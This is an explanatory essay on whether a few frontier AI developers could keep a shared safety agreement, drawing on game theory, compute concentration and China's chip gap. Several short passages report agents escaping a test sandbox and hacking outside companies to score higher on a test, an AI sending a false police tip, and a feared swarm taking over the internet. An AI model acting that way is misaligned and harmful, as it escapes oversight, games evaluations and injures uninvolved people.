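# AI safety governed by a few developers: whether the group can hold together, and why excluded states may resist

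## What would it mean for a few AI developers to govern safety for everyone?

When a few developers govern AI safety, the handful of companies able to build the most capable AI systems decide how to handle the risks those systems pose to everybody. They may do so alone or with a government's backing. A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The best known in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. A model is a very large program that a company trains on text, images and computer code. It can write, reason and program, and increasingly it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step.

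In 2026 these companies began to draft common safety rules. The rules can last only if the companies follow them even when they would gain by breaking them, and if outside states and citizens tolerate rules they had no part in writing.

### What the rules would cover

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) defines governing as setting rules for the use of systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding violators to account. Ball lists tasks for which only the developer of a frontier model can take primary responsibility. The developer can check its training data for security vulnerabilities, harden the model against users who try to trick it out of its safeguards, watch for illicit requests, publish what it knows about risks, and give models to government for national-security testing before release.

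By late 2026 the proposals had become more intrusive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access like an employee's, to verify that the developer keeps its commitments. Without such access, an outsider sees the finished model but little of how the company trained it.

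One example of an incident report came in October 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The White House responded that companies must report security incidents and remedy the harm, and that this was "not optional".

Pacing is the most contested item. It means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. But even pacing would require companies to give up some of the capability gains they compete on, whereas a rule about reporting accidents would hardly affect those gains.

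These decisions affect people outside the country where a company makes them. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, described the dangers of advanced AI as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible, and expected them to spill across borders and generations. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents needed only an internet connection to reach their victims, who could have been anywhere. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet by hijacking the computers on it. This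 is only one executive's fear, but such a failure would not stop at the American border.

The same goes for useful capabilities. Axios reported that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Hospitals and banks all over the world run such software. Whoever decides who may use such a model, and when, also has a large say in who can repair their systems first.

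Caution can also harm people abroad. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, and three companies agree to a delay that holds up the cures, patients in Lagos will wait as long as patients in San Francisco, without having been consulted.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers worried about rivalry among AI developers years before the present boom. In January 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, warned of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening". The political scientist Allan Dafoe quoted the remark in slides for a machine-learning conference and listed "AI Oligopolies" as a problem in the same slides. An oligopoly is a market with so few suppliers that each must consider how the others will respond.

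Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, which set out much of the programme for AI governance as an academic field, discussed oligopoly and racing in separate chapters. The political economy chapter covered the concern that a few firms would capture most of the value from AI services, and the international security chapter covered the concern that racing rivals would skimp on safety. Dafoe came closest to joining the two in a later chapter, writing that safety might be possible in a cooperating world of many powers, but that it "may require concentration of power and authority".

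Dafoe also conjectured that rivals are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI when they see a strong common interest, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, face little danger if someone cheats, and have little to gain from cheating. Dafoe thought AI looked unpromising on the last four conditions, but saw hope in the common interest, if the parties came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence, and in relations between China and the West, which in 2018 seemed fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. The first hope has held up better than the second. Amodei's 2026 plan recommends both safety talks with China and continued controls on exports to it.

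OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbs existing efforts, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. An international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power and require audits. Smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be exempt from these rules.

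OpenAI also proposed that companies begin voluntarily, followed by individual countries and eventually the international agency. In 2026, the companies were taking the voluntary step. OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

### How a safety agreement differs from a price cartel

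An agreement among oligopolists usually brings a cartel to mind. In a price cartel, suppliers agree to charge more or sell less than they would if they competed, so they gain at their customers' expense. Each member is tempted to undercut the others, and the public benefits when one does.

A safety agreement is a commitment among rival developers to test, disclose, delay or limit AI development for the sake of safety. Like cartel members, they are tempted to defect, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain on those who keep it. But if the rules are good, defection harms the public because a less careful system is released. The instability that makes cartels tolerable is therefore a danger here. Defection is also harder to detect than in a cartel, because a price cut has to reach customers to be useful, while a company can speed up its training in secret. This makes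 verification especially important.

The two kinds of agreement can still look alike from outside. Pacing restricts supply by delaying better models. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. Readers who distrust the industry will see this as a market leader asking to preserve the current ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf suspects regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Coordination can also raise legal problems even when the motive is good. Ball warned that companies could violate antitrust law even by sharing safety information directly, and wanted a third party to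 pass it between them.

### The argument for rule by a few

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. A developer that slows down alone loses ground, so caution has to be joint. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI; the signatories said that competitive pressure kept any single company from easing off.
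2. Joint caution requires a bargain, and a few parties can strike one more easily than many. Three companies form three pairs that have to come to terms. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528.
3. A few parties can also keep an eye on each other. Ball made a similar point about regulators: because a small number of firms build frontier systems, the law can follow what they do without a huge increase in the state's own capacity.
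4. Developers cut corners because they fear that someone will overtake them. Dafoe expected large rewards for moving first to push competitors below the level of caution they ought to choose. A developer that feels secure has less reason to skip a test.
5. An entrenched supplier is one with enough protection from new entrants that it can plan on keeping its place. An entrenched oligopoly can therefore afford delays that a crowded market would punish.

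The claims about bargaining and watching are fairly safe, but the claim about security is less certain. Dafoe thought it plausible that races grow more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he posed it as a research question and cited a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. "Secure" is also ambiguous. High barriers to entry protect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from newcomers but not from one another, so the three could still race even if no one else could enter the market.

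So the argument works only if the group is internally stable and the external threat to it is weak. Internal stability means that no member gains by leaving the group. The external threat is an outsider's ability to undo the group's agreement by competing with it, supplying others or refusing to comply.

### The counterargument

The reply starts from the same entrenchment and reaches the opposite conclusion.

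1. If the leading developers can count on keeping their place, everyone else can count on remaining a customer, under safety rules that the suppliers wrote.
2. States in that position have cause to object. In 2018 Dafoe already saw countries without AI industries worrying that the most rewarding part of the world economy was closing to them, and thought the worry could lead to "AI nationalism", in which governments pour resources into national champions. A current name for one version of this is sovereign AI, a state's effort to secure models, chips or data centres that no foreign power can withdraw.
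3. Such states have ways to act on the objection. They can pay for a rival developer or refuse to apply the rules. They can adopt open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and so getting some of its ability at a lower price.
4. If enough of this succeeds, the lead shrinks. The developers inside the agreement then see a competitor outside it who tests less and moves faster, and their reason for caution goes.

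If this is right, rule by a few tends to undermine itself, because the more firmly the few exclude others, the more reason the others have to try to end their exclusion. But most states could not build a frontier model, however much they resented depending on one. They also benefit when developers prevent accidents, so a government might dislike the arrangement and still go along with it. Dafoe saw a tension between security and autonomy, including national sovereignty, and much of the dispute is about how an outside government weighs the two. Its choice will depend partly on legitimacy, which can mean either an institution's right to rule or the belief, among those it affects, that it has that right.

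Fear of competitors outside the group already affects what its members are willing to do. Axios reported in July 2026 that American developers and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would let China, whose open-weight models were catching up, take the lead in AI.

### Three forms of the arrangement, and whom each leaves out

An excluded state is a country that hosts no frontier developer and has no vote on the safety rules that frontier developers follow. Who else is excluded depends on who makes the rules.

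The companies could act alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, Stan noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). In this form, no government, including the American one, would have a vote, and neither would voters or the developers who stay out. Myers West, who had advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI, had already objected to this pattern in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, an essay of early 2024, arguing that the largest technology firms have more economic power than many nations, and that when governments fail to coordinate, the firms create their own standard-setting forums, which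 become the real centre of governance.

A single government could back the companies. The nearest example is the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The backing is light so far. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Only Americans can vote for or against the government involved.

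Supporters of this form want to keep China out of the rule-making. Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper on competition with China that democracies must lead in AI, and that the countries in the lead can shape the rules. China has capable developers of its own, so it is not strictly an excluded state, but it would have no vote. India and Brazil would have no vote either, and an argument about authoritarian government does not justify excluding them. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote mainly about US policy because Anthropic is an American company. He added that most of the recommendations were also relevant to the rest of the world, but that relevance would not give other countries a vote.

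Or the United States and China could reach an understanding. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. These steps fall well short of common rules. If common rules did follow, they would include China, the outsider best able to disrupt an American arrangement, but leave out nearly every other country. Those countries might also lose the option, which they have while Washington and Beijing compete, of turning to one when they dislike the other's terms.

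## How concentrated is frontier AI, and how secure is the lead?

The arguments for and against rule by a few both rest on the assumption that the leading developers are entrenched. Whether they are depends partly on companies that don't build frontier models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) divides the AI industry into layers, including hardware (such as chips), infrastructure (data centres and the cloud companies that rent out computing capacity) and models. A company's position can be secure in one layer but not in another.

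### Who owns the computing power

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

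OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI has also signed a cloud deal with Google, so Google supplies both of its closest rivals. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from xAI, the developer that Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. The deal, which also covers part of a second site, Colossus 2, costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

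Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the source for the details of these two deals, also estimated how much capacity the developers use. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably had under half of the world's capacity. A newcomer could in principle rent some of the rest. But OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the industry. If the two began with a 20% share and their capacity kept growing a third faster than the world's total, they would use about 80% of the world's capacity within five years.

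### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers score 100. Squaring makes one large supplier count for more than several small ones with the same combined share. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

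Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give Google about 25% of the world's AI computing power, Microsoft 17.5%, Amazon 12.5%, Meta 11.25% and Oracle 5%. The five contribute:

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,239

If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the remaining 29% adds at most about 140 points. The total is then below 1,400, which is under the threshold.

The index is less reassuring when owners are grouped by country, because the American companies' combined 71% share alone contributes 71² = 5,041. A customer in Nairobi who wants a low price can choose among several suppliers, but far fewer would suit a Kenyan government that fears dependence on Washington.

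The score for models also depends on what counts as one supplier. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft 30%, but Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. The two contribute 2,421 points to the score if counted separately and 4,761 if counted as one. A high score also doesn't prove that a supplier is entrenched. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. Judging whether those firms will keep their customers requires looking at what stops others from taking them.

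### China's shortage of chips

China is the most likely source of a challenger, and its main obstacle is hardware. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres, run by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, holds about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment on each building to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use, and Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were probably installed.

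SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap between the largest sites will probably not close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The world record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the record would roughly quadruple while Horinger grew by three quarters.

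China has plenty of buildings and electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put the capacity of its data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That gap is much smaller than the gap in AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they blamed American export controls for limiting its growth.

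One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

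Huawei is not much help to other countries either. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad. A government that wants to build a large data centre without American chips therefore has few suppliers to choose from.

### What keeps rivals out, and what lets them in

Large AI developers have lower average costs, according to the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, because training a model has a huge fixed cost while each use costs little. The same model can write code, edit documents and plan holidays, which spreads the fixed cost over many markets. They cited estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. If training costs grow faster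 than the market, the market can support fewer developers. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing for all purposes that year.

Newcomers face barriers besides money. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and talented colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay more to hire them. Customers tend to stay with the service they know. Korinek and Vipra thought this habit made a dominant position more stable, but they expected less lock-in than on a social network, because a ChatGPT user gains little from other people using it. Safety rules may also add compliance costs, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones.

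They also described an intelligence feedback loop, which could matter more than the other barriers. A developer with better models can use them to build the next generation faster than its rivals. If further progress does not become much harder, its lead grows with each round and could end in a monopoly. A monopoly would make the leader secure, but it would destroy the group of rough equals that a safety agreement needs.

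In late 2024 there was little sign of such a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories that had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had led the market alone a year earlier. In a public comparison where people chose between anonymous answers, OpenAI's best model would have beaten Google's about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

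Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, laboratories published their methods fairly freely, so newcomers could learn from them. Staff also took their knowledge with them when they moved, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Competition has since made developers more secretive, and newcomers can no longer learn as much from published papers.

It now looks harder for a new developer to reach the very top. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five places on its index, with Google next. All three companies were in Korinek and Vipra's top four two years earlier. The fourth was xAI, which now rents a data centre to Anthropic.

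Matching the performance of recent frontier models keeps getting cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had been OpenAI's best model on the index three weeks earlier. OpenAI made this saving itself, so the example does not show that an outsider could have done the same, but it does show how quickly a lead can lose its commercial value.

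### How far behind the open-weight models are

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is also a rough measure of China's lag. One way to measure it in months is to find when a closed model first reached the open model's score. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) noted that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, against 51 for GLM-5.2.

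On Epoch AI's general capability index, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months by May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. This suggests how long the leaders can keep a dangerous skill to themselves, though it does not prove that the overall lag had nearly doubled, because the two measures are different. If the pattern holds, anyone will be able to download today's best hacking abilities by the middle of 2027.

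Artificial Analysis also found a wider gap in October 2026, at 12 points compared with 3 on the previous version of its index. Part of the increase may come from the new version, which dropped some tests and added harder ones. But the 12-point figure also understates the gap for open models, because it is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had not yet published. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

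These averages hide large differences between tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warned against treating the gap as a single distance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, beat every other model at Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's nine tests, but scored 37% on difficult academic questions, compared with the leader's 68%. Many customers also do not need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese open-weight models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic large revenues.

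### The accusation of distillation

In September 2026, three American security agencies offered one explanation for how Chinese developers stayed so close with so few chips. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematically training their models on the outputs of American ones.

According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected that these companies broke the terms of use and had made it the core of their strategy. They also called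 DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of the data.

Some details of the accusation are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released the original R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025, months before either American model came out. The list could be right only about later versions of DeepSeek's models.

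The agencies may also overstate the role of distillation, since a company still needs chips, engineers and good methods to turn copied answers into a strong model.

If distillation is a large part of the explanation, though, the followers depend on the leaders. They can copy only what the leaders let them query, and copying alone will not put them ahead. The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with each other. By late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a combined American effort to cut off distillation, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and reported that the lead had grown from between three and six months to nine months. Parekh is a commentator summarising press reports, so the nine-month figure is weaker evidence than a test score.

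### A small group in a changing order

A small group of developers can stay in the lead while its members keep changing places, as happened in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis' index at the start of September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). On 27 October another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led by one point. By 17 November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's best October model, and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had passed Gemini. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was first.

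Which developer is ahead depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 26 November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on the team's own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

So the group outsiders face is fairly stable, but each member has two rivals that may overtake it within weeks. This doesn't fit well with the idea that secure companies can be patient. Frequent changes in the lead may still help cooperation, because a company that expects to regain first place after losing it has less reason to treat each loss as final.

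### Can the leaders pay for their place?

Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By May it was reportedly approaching $45 billion, and Cloutier and colleagues put it at over $65 billion in August. Recent figures for OpenAI are harder to find.

Costs have risen quickly too. Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic would double its spending on computing from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. In April the company signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of extra capacity. Anthropic's deal with xAI alone, at up to $15 billion a year, equalled half of its annualised revenue at the end of March, but less than a quarter by August.

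These commitments secure Anthropic's place by reserving capacity that a rival might otherwise rent, but they would become a heavy burden if its sales fell. Spending on AI chips and data centres already consumed most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Epoch AI expected this spending to approach $1 trillion a year across the industry in 2026, but saw no guarantee that it would keep growing rapidly after that. A long slump in investment would make it harder for developers to raise money. Google would probably suffer least, since it has a large advertising business to fall back on.

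### Chips are the most entrenched layer

Models are the least entrenched of the three layers. The leading developers have kept newcomers out of the top places for two years, but their ranking changes in less than two months, and anyone can download a substitute for many of their products.

The cloud companies are in a safer position than the developers. Five of them own most of the world's AI computing power, and their share has been rising. If a developer failed, the cloud companies that supply it would lose a large customer but could rent the data centres to somebody else.

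Chips are even harder to replace. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that Nvidia held 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024, and they noted near-monopolies at several earlier stages of chip production. Nvidia's position is weaker than that figure suggests, partly because it excludes Google's custom chips, which made up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia also gets about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers, according to Epoch AI, and some of them are designing their own chips. But these challengers are also large American companies, and Huawei, the main alternative from outside the United States, remains far behind.

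The group of frontier developers is therefore protected mostly by a shortage of chips and data centres, which no member except Google controls. Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft could equip a new competitor even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept their promises to each other.

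## When does a small group of rivals keep a safety agreement?

A safety agreement will last only if each developer expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help work out when this is the case. It gives each player a payoff for each outcome, a number for how much that player values it. Nobody has measured the payoffs of AI developers, so the numbers below are illustrations, but they help identify which facts about the industry matter.

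### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Imagine two developers that have agreed to pace. Each can cooperate by keeping to the agreed speed, or defect by secretly going faster. Each earns 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it wins customers and earns 7, while the other earns nothing. One developer's payoffs are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
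| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 7 | 2 |

Defecting gives a developer the better result in both columns, so both defect and end up with 2, although both would have preferred 4. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who believe nobody can stop the AI race usually have it in mind.

But the table leaves out the danger that led to the agreement. Suppose that going too fast could cause a disaster that hurts both developers. Suppose also that the danger comes from the most advanced system in existence, so one fast developer creates as much of it as two. Multiply the probability of the disaster by its cost to a developer, and call the result x. Every outcome in which somebody defects is now worse by x for both. With x = 4, the payoffs become:

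| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | −4 |
| Defect | 3 | −2 |

Each developer now does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is keeping the agreement or breaking it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, which are outcomes where no player gains by changing only its own choice. In one, both developers keep the agreement, and in the other, both break it.

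The stag hunt is therefore the better description when defecting endangers the defector enough. In this example, the game changes at x = 3, the extra profit from defecting against a cooperator (7 − 4). If the danger is smaller, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, even if both developers know that the danger is real.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the probability that it does. A mutual pause is worth 0 and building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so building alone is better only while q is below W / (W + D). Above that threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and 50% if they are equal.

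The essay was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual restraint cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Ash pointed out that a country that holds back cannot retaliate by building its own superintelligence once a rival has switched one on. The essay correctly answers that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, but the severity of the loss still affects how much the players have to trust each other. In the second table, a developer does better on average by cooperating only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. If the payoff for being left behind were 6 lower, it would have to be 89% sure.

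The size of W is also open to dispute. One reader of the essay replied that superintelligence might let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. An executive who believes this will accept more risk than the formula allows for someone with ordinary hopes. D may also be smaller for a company than for the public, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

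The developers' public statements sound more like a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce a model of the problem. But when nobody expects every developer to stop, a developer risks little by promising to stop if the others do.

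### How repeated dealings can hold an agreement together

If the danger is too small to create a stag hunt, an agreement can still survive because the developers will deal with each other again. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains how this works for prices. Companies keep the price high as long as everyone has done so, and return to full competition after the first violation. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger when the punishment lasts forever. The report credits the basic model to James Friedman's 1971 work.

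The threat works only on players who care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A δ of 0.8 means a company values a dollar next period at 80 cents now.

Let c be the payoff per period from mutual cooperation, d the payoff from defecting while the others cooperate, and p the payoff per period under punishment. A developer that always cooperates gets

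c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

A developer that defects gets d once and p from then on:

d + δp + δ²p + … = d + δp / (1 − δ)

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

With the payoffs from the first table (c = 4, d = 7 and p = 2), the threshold is 3/5, or 0.60. A developer more patient than that keeps the agreement.

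Now suppose the others take two periods to notice. The defector collects 7 twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.60, so δ must be at least 0.77. If there is also a 15% chance each period that the rivalry ends, for instance because one company fails or a government takes over the industry, future profits count for only 85% as much. The threshold is then 0.77 / 0.85, or about 0.91.

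The belief that the race will end soon is a bigger problem here than ordinary impatience. A company that discounts future profits at 20% a year has a δ of about 0.96 per quarter, which is above all three thresholds. But if detection takes two quarters, the same company would defect once it believed the race had more than a 19% chance of ending each quarter, or about 57% over a year. So a developer that thinks the race will probably end within a year has little reason to fear punishment, even if it is otherwise very patient.

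The threat of punishment also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for this. Retaliation must hurt the cheater enough to deter cheating, and carrying it out must be in the others' interest. In a safety agreement, the other developers would retaliate by racing too, which also endangers them, so they may prefer to complain without retaliating.

A punishment aimed only at the cheat would be better. The report mentions shipping companies said to have chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival. AI developers could instead require each member to put down a large deposit and forfeit it for cheating.

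### Catching the cheat

George Stigler stressed in 1964 that a cartel has trouble punishing price cuts it can't see. Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled the consequences twenty years later. In a simplified version of their model presented by Ivaldi and colleagues, two companies each see only their own price and sales. A company that suddenly sells nothing can't tell whether its rival has cheated or demand has collapsed. If it always forgave a bad period, the rival could cheat and blame the market. So it has to start a price war after every bad period, including some when nobody cheated.

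A price war also hurts companies that didn't cheat, so the best one is only as long as it must be to deter cheating. In this model, with δ = 0.8 and perfect information, two periods of punishment are enough. If demand collapses in one period out of five, three periods are needed. If demand collapses half the time or more, no price war is long enough, because companies are punished so often anyway that cheating adds little to their punishment.

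AI developers face a similar problem when a rival releases a surprisingly good model. The rival may have broken a limit on training or found a more efficient method that the agreement allowed. If the others respond by racing, an honest breakthrough could end the agreement, but if they don't, developers that cheat can claim to have had a breakthrough. A temporary response, such as suspending the limits for three months, would follow Green and Porter's logic. But developers would race during those months and keep the capabilities they gained.

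Secrecy and speed make a safety agreement harder to keep. A developer can secretly use a better model internally for months, and the faster the technology improves, the more a cheating developer gains before the others notice. When the lead changes within two months, as it did in the autumn of 2026, inspectors who need three months to uncover a secret training run will probably be too late.

Economists disagree less about how innovation affects cooperation than about how growth does. In theory, a growing market makes cooperation easier because companies have more future profit to lose, but growth can also attract newcomers. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model of two companies, growth of 50% per period lowers the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation from 0.50 to 0.33. A 30% chance per period of an invention that drives one company out of the market raises it to 0.71. AI has both fast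 growth and frequent inventions, and for a developer that expects the next invention to be decisive, the effect of innovation is likely to outweigh that of growth.

### How many members?

Suppose that n companies share a market equally, selling identical products at a high agreed price. Call their total profit per period π. Each earns π/n. A company that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market, and thus all of π, for one period. The price war then reduces everyone's profit to zero. Cooperation holds if (π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, or

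δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

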